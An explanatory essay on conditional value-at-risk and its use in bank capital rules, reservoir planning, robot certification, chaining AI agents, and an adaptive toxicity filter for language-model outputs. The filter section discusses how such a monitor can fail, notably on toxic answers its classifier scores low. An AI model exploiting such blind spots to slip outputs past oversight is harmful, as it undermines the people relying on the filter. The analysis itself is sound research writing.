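A bank's model forecasts risk each day, and the forecast is compared with the next day's profit or loss. To compare two models fairly, a supervisor needs a penalty that is lowest on average for the model with the correct forecast. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a penalty exists for it. Squared error works for the mean, and the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula works for VaR.

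No such penalty exists for CVaR alone, as an example with α = 0.5 shows. Investment P always loses 1. Investment Q loses 2 with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise, so the worst half of its outcomes also has an average loss of 1. If a coin toss decides which of the two a bank holds, the average loss in the worst half is 1.25. A valid penalty would have to be lower on average for a forecast of 1 than for a forecast of 1.25 under both P and Q. It would then also be lower on average for a forecast of 1 under the coin toss, where the correct forecast is 1.25.

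Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel proved in 2016 that VaR and CVaR are elicitable as a pair, so a supervisor can compare models that forecast both. A supervisor can also test a single CVaR forecast by averaging the losses beyond VaR, but a year of 250 trading days would provide only about six such losses.

The Basel rules avoid the problem by setting capital with CVaR and testing the model with VaR. They don't explain this choice or mention elicitability. The backtesting chapter of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* requires a bank to count the days in the past year on which it lost more than its one-day 99% VaR. The count determines a multiplier for the bank's capital requirement. The last two columns below give the chance of each result if days are independent.

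| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | Model with twice the correct breach rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | under 0.1% | 3% |

A year of data is therefore too little to catch many bad models. The test also ignores the size of each breach, which the Committee adopted CVaR to measure. A bank with a VaR of €1 million records one breach whether it loses €1.5 million or €150 million. Regulators test individual trading desks at two levels, and a desk loses the right to use its own model after more than 12 breaches at 99% or more than 30 at 97.5%. This checks a second point in the tail but still doesn't measure the size of the losses.

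The rules still use VaR for losses from borrowers defaulting, at 99.9% over one year. The Committee accepts that no bank can check such a forecast directly, since losses would exceed a correct one only about once in a thousand years. Banks have to rely on stress tests and similar indirect evidence.

Ten years after the revised framework, few banks use CVaR models to set their capital. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes worldwide adoption of the internal models as very limited. Canada and Japan have implemented the standards, and the EU will apply them from January 2027 with three years of temporary relief. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 without a start date. British banks can keep their existing models until January 2028, according to the financial regulation blog Regulation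 Tomorrow (2026). *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that risk managers expect the latest reforms to increase the use of internal models only slightly. Banks without internal models use a standardised method, for which the Committee proposed risk weights based on expected shortfall.

### Saving water for a drought

The operator of a hydropower reservoir has to decide how much water to use now and how much to keep. Using it now saves fuel at gas or coal plants, but if the next season is dry, the operator may have to burn much more expensive fuel or cut off customers. Brazil, which relies heavily on hydropower, added CVaR to its official planning models in 2013.

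Planning software usually works backwards from the last stage. At each stage it calculates the cost that would follow from each of several possible water inflows. An ordinary plan minimises the average of these costs, while a risk-averse plan minimises a blend of the average and CVaR, which gives extra weight to the most expensive inflows.

Suppose there are five equally likely inflows, α is 0.2, and the average and CVaR each count for half. The driest season then has a weight of 0.6 and each of the others 0.1. The costs below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

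| Plan | Very dry | Dry | Normal | Wet | Very wet | Average | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the water now | 100 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 32 | 66 |
| Save the water | 60 | 40 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 36 | 48 |

Saving water costs $4 million more on average but $40 million less in the driest season. The extra $4 million is in effect an insurance premium, and the operator can ask whether customers would want to pay it. Saving is the better plan when CVaR makes up more than about 9% of the blend.

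The extra weight compounds when the software applies it at every stage, as with dynamic CVaR in reinforcement learning. Three very dry seasons in a row have a probability of 0.8% if the seasons are independent. With a weight of 0.6 on the driest season at each stage, the three-season drought counts as if its probability were 21.6%. With CVaR alone, it would count as certain. Even a small weight on CVaR can therefore make a long-range plan very cautious, and the operator should look at the cost over the whole period before choosing the weight. Some of that caution may be justified, because dry seasons often follow one another and a model with independent inflows underestimates the probability of long droughts.

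### A deposit for each robot

Robot designers have no regulator that prescribes a risk measure. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) imagine a certification agency that requires the owner of a self-driving car to leave a deposit before the car goes on the road, to cover fuel, repairs, crashes and other costs. They define the risk of operating the car as the size of this deposit.

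They argue that neither the average nor the worst case is a suitable basis for the deposit in general. Few passengers would be reassured that a car doesn't crash on average, and a car that had to rule out every crash could never drive.

The four coherence axioms can be read as practical rules for setting the deposit. Subadditivity, for example, means that the deposit for two robots together shouldn't exceed the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

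Majumdar and Pavone add two more axioms. If two robots' costs always rise and fall together, the deposit for their combined cost should equal the sum of their separate deposits. If two tasks have the same probability of each possible cost, their deposits should be equal. CVaR satisfies all six axioms, and every measure that does is an average of CVaRs at different values of α.

They also show how two popular alternatives can go wrong. The first pair of controllers faces four equally likely disturbances, and the second pair faces three outcomes with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Lower costs are better.

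| Measure | Costs of the better controller | Costs of the worse controller | Better controller's score | Worse controller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus variance | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3, 4 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| VaR at α = 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 1.99, 10 billion | 2 | 1.99 |

Both measures favour the worse controller. Adding the variance penalises the first controller for occasionally doing better than the second, and VaR leaves out a 20% chance of a cost of 10 billion. For the second pair, CVaR at α = 0.3 is 2.67 for the better controller and about 6.7 billion for the worse one.

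The argument is strongest for decisions like these, where the costs are amounts of money. It is weaker for low-level control. A humanoid robot may have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target, but it can't do one task without the other, so it is unclear what the sum of two separate deposits would mean. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether the axioms about adding costs should apply there. Putting a price on a fatal crash is also a moral judgement, which the agency has to make because the axioms don't supply it. The survey *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) still describes coherent measures as a prominent class, valued for their mathematical properties and intuitive appeal.

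### Choosing a chain of AI agents

In many AI systems, several agents work in sequence rather than side by side like the two robots in the deposit example. A developer can choose between agents for each step, and Shabadi and Alur (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, look for the sequence with the lowest tail loss.

An agent graph shows the options for completing a task. Each arrow is an agent, and each route from start to finish is a sequence of agents that completes the task. In one example, a drone can reach its target through either of two rooms, and a separately trained agent flies each leg. An agent's loss is higher the closer it flies to an obstacle. The loss for a route is the largest loss of any agent on it, not the sum, because a safe second leg doesn't make up for a near-collision on the first.

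Testing every route becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Ten steps with a choice of two agents at each give 1,024 routes, although there are only 20 agents. The algorithm, BucketedVaR, avoids testing them all by using the union bound, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their probabilities. To find a loss limit that a route exceeds at most 10% of the time, the algorithm can divide the 10% among the agents. If the first agent exceeds the limit 3% of the time and the second 7%, the route exceeds it at most 10% of the time.

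The algorithm divides the 10% into small units, such as 100 units of 0.1%. It then works through the graph from the start, keeping the best route found to each point for each number of units used, and extends these routes one agent at a time. On a navigation task with eight agents in sequence, it gave the agents 16, 0, 10, 23, 19, 11, 7 and 14 units. Agents with heavier tails need more units, because a larger allowance means a lower quantile.

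Shabadi and Alur prove that the estimate is unlikely to be far too low. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is no lower than the route's quantile at 1 − α − γ, where

γ = |V| √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) / (2n) ).

Here |V| is the number of points in the graph, d is the number of units and n is the number of samples. The guarantee is weak at realistic sample sizes. For nine points, 100 units, 10,000 samples and 95% confidence, γ is 0.26. The guarantee then allows an estimate meant to be exceeded in 10% of runs to be exceeded in up to about 36%. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about seven million samples.

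If the agents' losses are independent, a second theorem limits how far the estimate can exceed its target. At α = 0.1, the target is the best route's 90% quantile, and with enough samples and units the estimate is no higher than that route's 90.5% quantile.

Both theorems concern VaR. The algorithm approximates CVaR by averaging its VaR estimates at all the smaller tail fractions, but the best route may differ from one fraction to another. Suppose route A has a VaR of 4 at both 5% and 10%, while route B has 6 at 5% and 1 at 10%. The average is 4 for A and 3.5 for B. Averaging the lowest value at each fraction gives 2.5, which is lower than either route's average. A developer should therefore recalculate CVaR from fresh runs of the chosen route.

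The experimental results were more encouraging than the first guarantee. On simulated navigation, robot-arm and box-carrying tasks, the algorithm found the same best route as an exhaustive search, and its estimates were within a couple of percentage points of the intended quantile. The estimates remained accurate for a simulated chain of 40 agents.

None of the experiments used language models. Agents built on the same language model may well fail on the same inputs, so their losses may be more strongly correlated than those in the experiments. In an artificial test, the estimates were reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 but poor when the losses were perfectly correlated. The union bound still holds in that case, so the estimates are too pessimistic, but if they are more pessimistic for some routes than for others, a developer could choose the wrong route.

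### Adjusting a filter during use

A developer can continue to control a system's tail loss after releasing it. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this by adjusting a single setting after every result. It extends conformal methods, which use observed errors to keep a long-run error rate near a target.

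In their main test, the setting is the strictness of a toxicity filter. A language model produces several candidate answers, and an automatic classifier blocks any whose toxicity score is above a limit λ. The loss R is the true toxicity of the worst answer that gets through, or zero if the filter blocks them all. After each round, the method calculates

ℓ = c + max(R − c, 0)/α,

where c is a running estimate of the threshold at which the tail begins. This is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for a single loss. The method then lowers λ by a small multiple of ℓ minus the target, or raises it if ℓ is below the target. It also updates c using all the losses so far.

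The paper's settings are a target CVaR of 0.1 over the worst 15% of rounds and a multiple of 0.05. If c is 0.05, ℓ is 0.05 after a harmless answer and the limit rises by 0.0025. With the same c, ℓ is 3.05 after an answer with a toxicity of 0.5 and the limit falls by 0.1475, which cancels the effect of 59 harmless answers.

Chen and colleagues prove that CVaR over all T rounds exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the inputs after seeing the filter's setting. For an average loss, the excess would shrink like 1/T. The constant for CVaR is large, so with the settings above and a filter that initially blocks nothing, the proven upper bound on CVaR is about 0.27 after 10,000 rounds and 0.115 after a million.

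The guarantee depends on having a completely safe option, which here means withholding every answer. It also applies only to the history as a whole, so most of the toxic answers could fall in one week or reach one group of users.

The test used Llama 3.2 3B and a standard set of prompts that tend to draw toxic text. In one version the mix of answers stayed constant, and in two others it shifted towards more toxic ones, gradually or in jumps. CVaR stayed close to 0.1 in all three but fluctuated more when the mix changed. A fixed filter, set using the first 1,000 samples, kept CVaR well below the target by blocking far more than necessary.

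The "human" toxicity scores in this test came from another classifier. In real use, people or a more reliable system would have to rate the answers shown to users, which could cost more than running the filter. The researchers also made the answers more toxic by selecting those that the filter scored highly. Toxic answers that the filter scores low would be harder to control, and the method might have to block nearly everything.

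A second test used the method to adjust the share of a portfolio held in American stocks, with the rest in government bonds. From 1991 to 2025, the method kept CVaR close to its target, an average daily loss of 1% over the worst 15% of days. CVaR modestly exceeded the target in crises such as 2008 because the method can only cut stock holdings after losses have begun.

### What benchmarks could borrow

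Banks and reservoir operators measure losses in money, so they can add losses from different sources and treat a loss of 10 as twice as bad as a loss of 5. Many AI benchmarks have only a judge's score between 0 and 1. Changing that scale can reverse a ranking by CVaR, as it did for one pair of models in *SHARP*. Choosing agents by their largest loss has the same problem if one agent's loss measures invented facts and another's measures leaked personal data. Evaluators could convert some failures into hours of repair work or the cost of refunds, though many harms have no agreed price.

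The Basel Committee also sets one value of α for every bank before anyone sees the results. A benchmark's designers usually choose their own.

The most useful practice to copy is checking forecasts against later outcomes. An evaluator could use a benchmark to predict the loss that 1% of a model's answers will exceed in use. The operator would then rate 10,000 randomly chosen answers from real conversations. If the prediction is correct, about 100 of them should exceed that loss, and sampling error would rarely take the count outside 80 to 120. A count of 160 would mean the benchmark's scenarios or base weights don't match real use. This is a much stronger test than a bank can run with 250 trading days. The 100 worst answers would also give a direct estimate of CVaR at α = 0.01.
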